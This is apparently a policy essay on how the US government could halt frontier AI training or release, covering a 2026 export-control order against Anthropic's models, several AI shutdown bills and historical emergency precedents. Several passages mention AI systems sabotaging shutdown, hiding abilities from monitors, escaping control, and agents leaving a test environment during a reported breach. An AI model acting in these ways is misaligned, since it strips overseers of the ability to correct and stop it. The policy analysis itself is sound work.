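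When the Remote Access Security Act passed the House, its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" under existing law. In June the bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee. On June 25, while Anthropic's models were offline, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to close the loophole. This makes it awkward for the department to claim that it already had power over remote access. A judge would not treat the bill as decisive, though, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power they think an agency may already have.

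Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people to obey an order that did not require the shutdown. But relying on that reading to stay online would have been reckless, because a wilful breach of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

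### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit from a customer

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order within two days. They argued that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Defenders had been using the models to find flaws in their own systems.

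On 18 June two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick 12 questions. The text is in Rep. Sam Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Among other things, they wanted to know:

- what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use;
- whether models that remained on sale had the same capability;
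- whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first;
- what it would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide.

The members asked Lutnick to reply by 26 June. When the NRC shuts down a reactor, it has to answer several of these questions in the order itself.

Anthropic did not sue over the order. It was negotiating with officials almost daily and had recently filed for a stock market listing. The first challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that some of the company's developers were Canadian and that it had lost access overnight to the model at the centre of its work. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that fell behind in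 such a fast-moving field could not catch up.

Legion had a better claim to standing than a campaign group would, because it could point to a contract and idle engineers. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction. It argued that the department had exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, and that the models were informational materials, which IEEPA protects. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger does best to argue that officials had no power to act.

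No judge is known to have ruled on any of this. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026). The department can therefore send another such letter, and the company that receives it will have no ruling to rely on.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington on 15 June and kept talking to them for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on an approved list, including their foreign staff. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

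He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, a drawback Anthropic accepted to end the dispute even though it had thought the original problem minor.

The company also made promises that went well beyond the jailbreak, agreeing to give the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, lend it staff and computing power for testing, and report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn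 on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile, but the government ended June with more influence over Anthropic's releases than it had at the start.

The letter may have had more effect as a warning to other developers than it did directly in the 18 days it was in force. On the day of the partial reprieve, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request, though it might have agreed to this without the letter. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review process in the President's June order.

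The negotiations were slightly quicker than a reactor owner's challenge to an immediate NRC order. But Anthropic could not count on a decision by any fixed date, and the government could add conditions during the talks.

### Sending the same letter on the Monday

If Lutnick sent a similar letter to the company with six weeks of training left, the company would need a licence before sharing the half-trained model with any foreign person. It could keep training without exporting anything, because its American engineers could still work on the run using the chips in Texas.

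The letter would still affect the company's foreign researchers, since giving them the weights would probably count as a release. Frontier developers rely heavily on foreign talent, and losing those people for six weeks could slow a training run or make it less safe, but it probably would not stop the run. In June the ban ended up applying to all customers because Anthropic could not identify the foreign ones in 90 minutes. An employer already knows which of its staff need work visas, so it could remove their access that afternoon and continue the run with everyone else.

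The Remote Access Security Act would do little to change this. It would settle that the department can require a licence for a foreigner who logs in from Toronto, but it still would not cover an American company training its own model with American staff.

Officials would also find it harder to verify a halt to training. In June, anyone with an account could check Anthropic's compliance by trying to use Fable 5, but nobody outside the company would see whether a training run had stopped.

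## Can a statute give the power to halt without a licensing regime?

Congress could pass a permanent law that lets an official order companies to stop training models, even if they need no permission to start. Federal mine law works this way. A coal company needs no federal operating licence, but under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the miners out until the danger has passed.

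The main difference between this standing halt power and a licence is that a developer can train without first getting the government's approval. Training is lawful until the government makes a case against it, and becomes lawful again when the order ends. The government doesn't have to issue permits, but it must justify each halt. It also doesn't have to declare an emergency, and because Congress would write the law for AI, the government wouldn't need to find a foreign lender to the data centre before acting.

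Several proposals from the second half of 2026 include some version of this power, though most are aimed at finished models. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An outline doesn't settle the legal definitions, so this proposal is still too vague to compare with the others, where the definitions determine whether the government could stop the Monday run.

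### A kill switch for products

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It would require large developers to keep the means to shut their models down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to shut the models down. The company would carry out the order itself, as Anadolu Agency explains in *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, and officials would then check compliance through audits, operational data or site inspections. The Secretary would not need court approval. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

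The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with an instruction to shut it down;
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
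- it escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

The Monday company has had no such incident, so the Secretary could not issue an order. But the bill probably would not apply to the run even if the half-trained model had tried to escape, because of how it defines the companies and systems it covers.

The first test is easy to meet. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. At $2 an hour for each chip, a run on 100,000 chips passes that amount in about three weeks. But the company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Monday model fails both of these tests because it has no users and has earned nothing.

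The government could reply that the company qualifies because it sells older models. However, the bill ties both the sales and the revenue to "such technology", which most naturally means the system in question. On that reading, the bill would not cover even products already on sale if they were new. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the model had no revenue in 2025, and the bill could not cover it before January 2027. A court might avoid this odd result by treating a company's whole line of models as one technology.

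The Secretary could also change the definitions, which the bill requires the department to update by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. A new rule could lower the revenue test or drop it, but a rule covering models that no customer can use would be harder to defend. The bill lists actions an order may require, such as cutting off users, stopping the model from answering requests, and shutting it down, and these mostly concern a system in use. The list is not exhaustive, so the government could argue that shutting a system down includes ending its training, but the company would have a good argument that Congress wrote a law about products.

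An incident also counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the bill would cover such an incident.

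OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of the test. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached another company's systems. The department's reading makes more sense, because otherwise the exclusion would protect a company even when its testing harmed outsiders. The unreleased model would still not meet the sales and revenue criteria, though. The bill's text is date-stamped 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the drafters probably did not have that case in mind.

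Rep. Ted Lieu has acknowledged another gap in the bill, which as written would not affect open-weight models, according to an article posted by his office. Developers of these models publish the weights for anyone to download, and they can't switch off copies running on other people's computers. The last good chance to intervene therefore comes before release, which is a reason to want a halt power that covers training.

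### A bill that reaches training

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, goes much further. Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Development" covers training, and "internal use" covers what a company does with a model it has not released.

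The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make or release certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

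The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A site with 100,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of full speed would reach that figure in about 29 days, so the Monday run would have crossed it about two weeks earlier. A company also counts as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests the sponsors meant to cover runs still in progress.

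The company might still argue that the bill doesn't cover a half-trained model. A frontier model must first be a "foundation model", which the bill defines as a model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and the company could say that nobody is using its model in commerce yet. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would leave the Secretary with little development to suspend. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or in training" to the definition.

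The company's better defence is that its model isn't dangerous. The Secretary would not have to allege a violation, so a clean record would not protect the company by itself. But he would have to find that this model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a "present or impending" one. The government could argue that a risk can be present today even if the disaster is a year away, which would make the power much broader than "imminent" suggests. Even then, it could not justify a halt if the model's checkpoints had passed their tests, unless it had reason to distrust the tests or evidence of some other danger.

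The Secretary could issue a provisional order without going to a judge, based on a preliminary view of the facts. The order would bind the company on delivery for up to 45 days, and during that time courts could hear only constitutional claims. The company could ask for a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The NRC applies the same standard to its immediately effective orders. To keep the suspension in place longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The company could challenge that order in the federal district court in Washington.

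A developer could not easily avoid the order by moving the run. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knew of it and helped the developer break it, such as the owner of a rented data centre. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would apply to any model made by modifying the original weights. A developer would therefore violate the order by copying the latest checkpoint to a subsidiary and continuing the training there.

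The Secretary would still need to find out that a run was dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, rather than developers, for this purpose. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" with continuing access to their records. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. This would give the government some of the information that the NRC gets from its inspectors, although the developer would choose the auditor.

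After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to include rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By November, Trahan was reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Those duties would make the halt power more useful because officials would know more about what happens inside a company before release. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed by 26 November. Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December.

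Trahan's revision would also leave more room for the states. The July version bars them from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its definition of the audit area mentions any requirement to obtain "approval" as a condition of training, so it would probably stop California from creating its own training licence. It is less clear whether the July version would stop a state from ordering a halt, which California's emergency shutdown proposal would allow. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does, so a strict state licence might survive.

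### Asking a judge first

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill. The bill's threshold is close to the FRONTIER Act's. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. But Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relies on Politico's account of the draft.

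A judge can prevent a mistaken halt by ruling before it begins. Six weeks later, the judge may only be able to say that the government made a mistake. Ruling first means that training continues while the department gathers its evidence and makes its case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

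It is uncertain whether the judge could stop a training run. Press accounts mostly describe a power to block a model's release or deployment, and an Anthropic spokesperson told AFP that the government could "block or deter dangerous deployments". If the final text followed that description, the judge could not stop the Monday run and could act only once the company was ready to release the model.

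A bipartisan group of senators is considering something similar but has published no text. The negotiators are John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which retells a Reuters report. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, so the government could apparently act before a court reviewed the case. In September the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

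### Control at the point of release

The American AI Security Act is closer to a licence, though it would apply to releasing a model rather than training one. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, access to certain powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations.

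If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, whereas under a licence it would have to wait for approval. Gottheimer and Lawler's rule would protect companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but any delay inside the NSA could then have the same effect as approval. The review is only required before release, so the Monday company could finish its training run before it had to submit anything.

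The European Union's AI Act is already a law of this general type. A company can put a general-purpose model on the European market without a licence, but developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model. Under Article 93 it can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

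The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not need a court's permission first. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, so officials may hear about a training run well before the model is on sale.

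The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act could not stop a training run, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, even if the data centre is in France. The Commission could make a finished model much less valuable by keeping it out of Europe. Some developers might abandon a run for that reason, but one with enough American customers could carry on.

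| Proposal or law | Who gives the order? | Must a court agree first? | Does it reach training? | Can one order bind all developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | No | Probably not; it covers systems offered to others | No, only the company that had the incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | No | Yes, as well as deployment and internal use | No, each order names one developer |
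| Senate draft (no text) | The government; reports name no official | Apparently not | No, only release, as reported | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Yes | Unclear; reports describe release and deployment | Reports describe no such power |
| American AI Security Act | No halt order; release depends on an NSA review | No | No | No, the NSA reviews each model |
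| EU AI Act | European Commission | No | No, only access to the EU market | No, it acts against one developer at a time |

Of these, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to what the government wants on the Monday, but it still doesn't authorize a general halt. The Commerce Secretary could send an order to every frontier developer on the same day, provided he made a separate finding about each company's model and described what made it dangerous. He might be able to do that if the developers shared a flawed training method, but not if his reason was that the race between them was dangerous or that the President had signed an agreement with China, because neither is a fact about a particular model.

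These limits come from how the sponsors wrote the bill. A standing halt power does not have to name companies one at a time. Congress could adapt the clause for suspending all licences of a class to cover all training above a certain amount of computation. This power would work even if no company needed a licence.

### How a new law can close the emergency route

A standing halt power can also take options away from the government. Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could limit a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the bar applies to "any federal actor". A halt issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the court in Washington to block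 it.

Today, a President who feared a catastrophe from the Monday run could at least try IEEPA or the Defense Production Act. If the FRONTIER Act were law, that attempt would defy an express decision by Congress, which is where Justice Jackson thought a President's power was weakest. The clause also covers "conditioning" a developer's work, so officials might have trouble repeating their June bargain, which tied the lifting of export controls to Anthropic's promises.

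The bar depends on the government's reason. A President who claimed that disaster was close would have to use section 8, while one who wanted to keep the weights from foreign spies could still use any other law that applied. The company could then be in the strange position of trying to prove that catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason. Lutnick's June letter might have survived such a clause because it relied on the danger of foreign military intelligence use. But the administration's public defence was about a cyberweapon, and Anthropic's lawyers could have quoted it as evidence of the real reason.

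Anthropic's own draft may go further. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the draft would bar every department, agency or officer other than Commerce from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The published accounts mention no exception for suspensions ordered for other reasons. Unless the final text contains one, the Treasury could not enforce an IEEPA order against the Monday run. Commerce could go to the judge only with evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which it does not have. A law passed to block dangerous models would then leave the government with less legal power over the run than it has now.

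The loss would be modest for training, because the emergency statutes cover it poorly. It would be larger for released models, since the June letter took two of them offline within hours. Anthropic received that letter and has an interest in preventing another. Its spokesperson described the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June, according to *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* in Tom's Hardware. The company also has a fair complaint, because no judge ever ruled on the letter.

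The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such bar, but it could still weaken the emergency route. A company could argue that Congress considered when the government should shut down AI systems and chose to allow it only for products and only after an incident. Courts sometimes accept such arguments, though they give them less weight than an express prohibition.

The two House bills would also conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorise a halt on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security could argue that it was responding to a past incident rather than an imminent risk, but the company would reply that the department was really trying to prevent another incident. Congress could resolve the conflict by adding one sentence or repealing the exclusivity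 clause, but it might not do either in time for a President who had six weeks to stop a training run.

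## Which route stops training sooner?

To stop training, the government has to learn of the danger, decide to act, and write and deliver an order. The company then has to comply, and the order has to stay in force. A President can sign an emergency order in a day, but in several past cases officials lost far more time than that before anyone signed anything. A licensing regulator could save much of that time if Congress had already created it.

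### Learning of the danger

A regulator that licensed training runs would already know which companies were training large models, where, and whom to call. Officials relying on emergency powers might have to find this out during the crisis, because no federal law requires developers to report their training runs.

California's reporting law, passed in 2025, does little to fill this gap. It covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An alarming test result from a half-trained model would not qualify. Even for a serious incident, a developer has 15 days to report, more than a third of the time left in the Monday run.

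In November a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting that deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The panel also wants independent testers to check models through all stages of training, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Those checks matter more than the deadlines, because a company can report only what it has noticed and recognised as dangerous.

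A licence makes early warning more likely but does not guarantee it, because a regulator with excellent information can still miss something. On 11 September 2001, American Airlines Flight 77 turned off its course and disappeared from controllers' screens in Indianapolis. According to the 9/11 Commission, the Federal Aviation Administration's radar was still tracking the plane, but the software did not display the data for eight minutes. When the plane reappeared, the controllers had either stopped looking or were looking in the wrong direction. It flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone noticing. The NRC was also slow, taking 19 weeks to find the faulty pipe calculations.

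### Deciding to act

The quickest decision in these cases came from people who did not wait for their superiors. By 9:03 a.m. on September 11, 2001, two planes had hit the World Trade Center. A manager at the FAA's Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, asked headquarters whether to stop all take-offs nationwide. While executives discussed this, the Command Center gave the order at 9:25. At 9:42, staff there learned from news reports that a plane had struck the Pentagon, and Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport.

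The FAA used its ordinary authority over air traffic. President Bush did not declare a national emergency over the attacks until 14 September, when flights had already begun to resume.

Another decision on the morning of September 11, 2001, had to go up the chain of command, and nobody made it in time. At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighter jets to intercept United Airlines Flight 93. The Command Center told them that people well above them had to decide. The 9/11 Commission found that FAA headquarters had still not asked for military help when the plane crashed at 10:03. A licensing law could let a named official act alone, whereas only the President can declare a national emergency.

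Decisions take longer when the danger is uncertain. In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA let the model keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. Europe's regulator and at least 42 other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*, while the FAA continued to vouch for its safety. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

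In the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, attributed the timing to new evidence that investigators had found in the wreckage that day. Together with better satellite data, it suggested that the two accidents might share a cause. The FAA (2019) later told Congress that "fact-based, data-driven decision making" had guided its response. Reints (2019), in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*, described the President as reversing the agency's position. New evidence and political pressure may both have played a part. Kaji, Maile and Stoddart (2020), in *Lawmakers fault Boeing, FAA following 737 Max investigation*, reported a House committee's conclusion that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" in the months between the first crash and the grounding.

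The episode supports a serious objection to relying on regulators. When a regulator wrongly stops an industry, everyone can see the idle planes or chips and add up the losses, but nobody can identify an accident that a correct order prevented. Officials therefore have a reason to wait for more proof, as the NRC's staff did at Davis-Besse. The head of an AI agency would feel the same pressure before idling 100,000 chips at a company with a clean record.

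Presidents hesitate too, and for similar reasons. On 1 March 1933, during a run on American banks, George Harrison, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warned Washington that his bank's gold had fallen below the legal minimum. He wanted President Hoover to close every bank in the country temporarily. According to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, Hoover refused even to meet his Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve Board about it. By 4 March, banks in 37 states had closed or were limiting withdrawals. Hoover left office that day without ordering the closure, and his successor issued the order.

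Officials may hesitate under either route. But a staged licence stops the run at the end of each stage until the regulator decides whether it can continue, while under emergency powers the run continues until the President decides to halt it.

The legal test for a halt can also slow the decision. California's panel would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model, according to UA.News. The state would act only if the company refused to contain the danger itself, so officials would first have to ask the company and wait for a reply.

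### Writing and delivering the order

Once officials have decided, the paperwork can be very quick under either route. In 2001 the FAA put its spoken ban on take-offs into writing within three minutes, according to AIN (2007), an aviation magazine. A formal notice closing the country's civil airports followed at 10:39. In 1971 the FAA and the military had drawn up a plan for clearing the skies, but the officials on duty in 2001 probably did not know it existed.

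They managed without it because they already had a way to reach everyone. Controllers were in radio contact with pilots, and two airline representatives worked beside FAA staff in the Command Center. Those representatives passed the order to the airlines, according to Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World*. An AI regulator could similarly require each licensed developer to have someone on call with the authority to stop a training run.

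The 737 MAX order fills less than two pages of the Federal Register. It cites a standing power to issue orders that take effect immediately when an emergency threatens air safety, then sets out the evidence, the penalties and the right to ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days. Its sensible exceptions let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing and let airlines get permits to move empty aircraft to a base for storage or repairs. An order to stop training would need exceptions too, at least for saving a checkpoint and for safety tests on the frozen model.

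Franklin Roosevelt was almost as quick with an emergency power. *Proclamation 2039* (Roosevelt, 1933) declared a national emergency and closed the banks at 1:00 am on Monday 6 March, 36 hours after he took the oath of office. He could act that quickly because Treasury and Federal Reserve officials had written drafts for Hoover. The officials also had to decide what banks could still do. For example, they let customers open their safety deposit boxes and let savings banks pay out up to $10 for urgent personal needs (Financial History, 2023).

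Government lawyers could prepare an AI emergency order in advance in the same way, but the supporting evidence would be harder to prepare. For an IEEPA order, officials would have to trace the foreign money behind each data centre. A licensing regulator could take the names, addresses and chip counts from the companies' own applications.

### Stopping, and staying stopped

Compliance takes about as long under one statute as under another, because the engineers have to do the same work. After Sliney's order in 2001, about 4,500 aircraft had to land. Dwyre (2021) writes in *Shutting Down the Sky*, an account based on FAA records, that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 pm. AIN gives the FAA's official time as 2:16 pm. Even by the later time, clearing the airspace took less than five hours. Anthropic had 90 minutes in June 2026 and switched its models off that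 night.

A licence could still make a safe stop faster by requiring preparation. According to Al Bayan, California's panel wants developers to agree with their cloud providers on shutdown procedures, including how to stop training, and to have independent experts test those procedures regularly. A licence also gives a reluctant company a stronger reason to comply. For example, an airline that kept flying the 737 MAX risked losing the certificate it needed to fly any of its planes.

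The halt also has to last. The FAA partially reopened American airspace two days after the September 11 attacks, although private aircraft stayed grounded longer, as Flight International reported. The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date and stayed in force until the FAA signed a new order on 18 November 2020, after a 20-month review. The 737 MAX order is the better precedent for a long halt, because the FAA never had to go back to Congress or renew an emergency.

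Roosevelt's bank holiday would have lapsed after four days. He called Congress back for Thursday 9 March, and that day it passed the Emergency Banking Act and he extended the holiday. According to Financial History (2023), the first title of the Act retroactively confirmed his authority under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War statute. Greene records in *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* that the Treasury secretary praised Congress for its "extraordinary rapidity".

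Congress took three days to ratify the bank closure in 1933, when the crisis was already in every town and many bankers and regulators had come to want the closure. A President might reasonably hope to halt a frontier run on weak authority and have Congress ratify the order afterward. But if the run has passed its tests and its developer insists it is safe, members of Congress may see no reason to hurry, and a court could block the order in the meantime.

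The bank holiday also depended on existing bank supervisors. The regional Federal Reserve Banks sent the Treasury lists of banks they thought sound, and the Treasury licensed those it approved. The first reopened on 13 March, and by 15 March banks holding 90 per cent of the country's banking resources had reopened. A President who stopped all AI training by emergency order would have no comparable officials to tell him which runs could safely restart.

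### The Monday run in hours and days

The table measures time from when someone inside a developer first has evidence that frontier training should stop. It compares an emergency order with an order from a licensing regulator that is already fully staffed. Each figure either comes from a real case or is an assumption.

| Stage | Licensing regulator | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the danger | 2 days (assumption: 24 hours to report and 24 to check) | 15 days (assumption: the same as California's current reporting deadline) |
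| Deciding | 3 days (precedent: the 737 MAX, after the second crash) | 3 days (precedent: from Harrison's warning to Hoover's last day) |
| Writing and delivering the order | 4 hours (assumption: standard form, known contacts) | 36 hours (precedent: from Roosevelt's oath to his proclamation) |
| Stopping the run | 48 hours (precedent: the deadline for the Surry reactors) | 48 hours (assumption: the same as under a licence) |
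| Total | 7 days 4 hours | 21 days 12 hours |

On these figures, the regulator stops training about two weeks sooner, mostly because it finishes the learning stage 13 days earlier. That stage takes up 70 per cent of the time on the emergency route, whereas the regulator's longest stage is deciding.

If the President decides at 9:00 am on the Monday, an emergency order stops training on Thursday evening. A licensing order given at the same moment would stop it 32 hours sooner, on Wednesday afternoon, but that difference matters little in a run with six weeks left. However, the regulator would have learned of the danger 13 days earlier, so it could have decided on 24 November, when almost eight weeks remained.

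The learning figures are the weakest in the table. If the purpose of the halt were to carry out an international agreement, the government would have nothing to discover, and the two routes would finish about a day apart. The 15 days may also be too low for the emergency route, because no law would oblige the developer to tell the government anything.

The three days for deciding are also optimistic, because they leave out the months the FAA let the 737 MAX fly after the first crash. If a regulator or a President waited that long, the Monday run would finish before anyone wrote an order.

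The table also leaves out the time needed to create the regulator. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that would have required a kill switch, and Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a weaker law based on reporting. He ordered recommendations in September 2026 and received them in November. The state still has no power to shut a model down. Its legislators can propose bills from 7 December, the Monday on which the President in the example wants to act.

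Congress showed in 1933 that it can pass a law in a day, but it could not hire and train inspectors that quickly. If it created an AI licensing agency now and the agency needed 18 months before it could issue its first suspension, a developer could complete six consecutive three-month training runs in that time.

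## Which route is more likely to survive in court?

An order to halt training would stand a better chance in court under a statute written for AI training than under an emergency law written for something else. Even under a clear statute, the regulator would need to give good reasons for the order. Judges have blocked regulators who plainly had the power to suspend a permit but gave poor reasons for using it.

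The company in the Monday example could sue on six grounds. It could argue that no statute authorises the halt, that the halt is a major question requiring clear authorisation from Congress, or that the decision was arbitrary. It could also claim that the government denied it a fair hearing, took its property without paying, or restricted its speech. Emergency orders are most vulnerable on statutory authority, while licence suspensions are most vulnerable to the claim that they were poorly reasoned.

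### How emergency measures have lost at the Supreme Court

When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952, two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. His lawyers relied instead on his constitutional powers, including his command of the armed forces. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that this command did not let Truman seize private property at home to keep production going. The government had warned that a steel shortage would endanger soldiers in Korea, and the Court ruled against Truman without rejecting this warning. A President who stopped the Monday run without a statute could therefore expect to lose even if the run was dangerous.

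In later cases officials had a statute but read it too broadly. During the coronavirus pandemic the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, banned many evictions. It relied on a 1944 law that lets it make rules to stop disease from spreading between states. The law gives examples, such as fumigating buildings and destroying infected animals. In August 2021 the Supreme Court sided 6–3 with landlords who had challenged the ban. It read the examples as limiting the general power to measures that act directly on the disease, whereas an eviction spreads disease only if the tenant moves and then infects someone. The ban covered at least 80 per cent of the country, and the Court expected Congress to speak clearly before giving an agency so much power.

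A judge could read Title I of the Defense Production Act the same way and limit its allocations power to orders that help get goods made and delivered.

In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency rule requiring about 84 million workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests. OSHA's statute lets it act at once, without public comment, against a grave danger to workers. The Supreme Court blocked the rule 6–3 in January 2022. It accepted that people could catch the virus at work, but not that this made it a workplace hazard in most jobs, because they could catch it everywhere else too. The Commerce Department's export control bureau would face a similar objection if it tried to stop an American company from training a model in the United States, because that is not an export.

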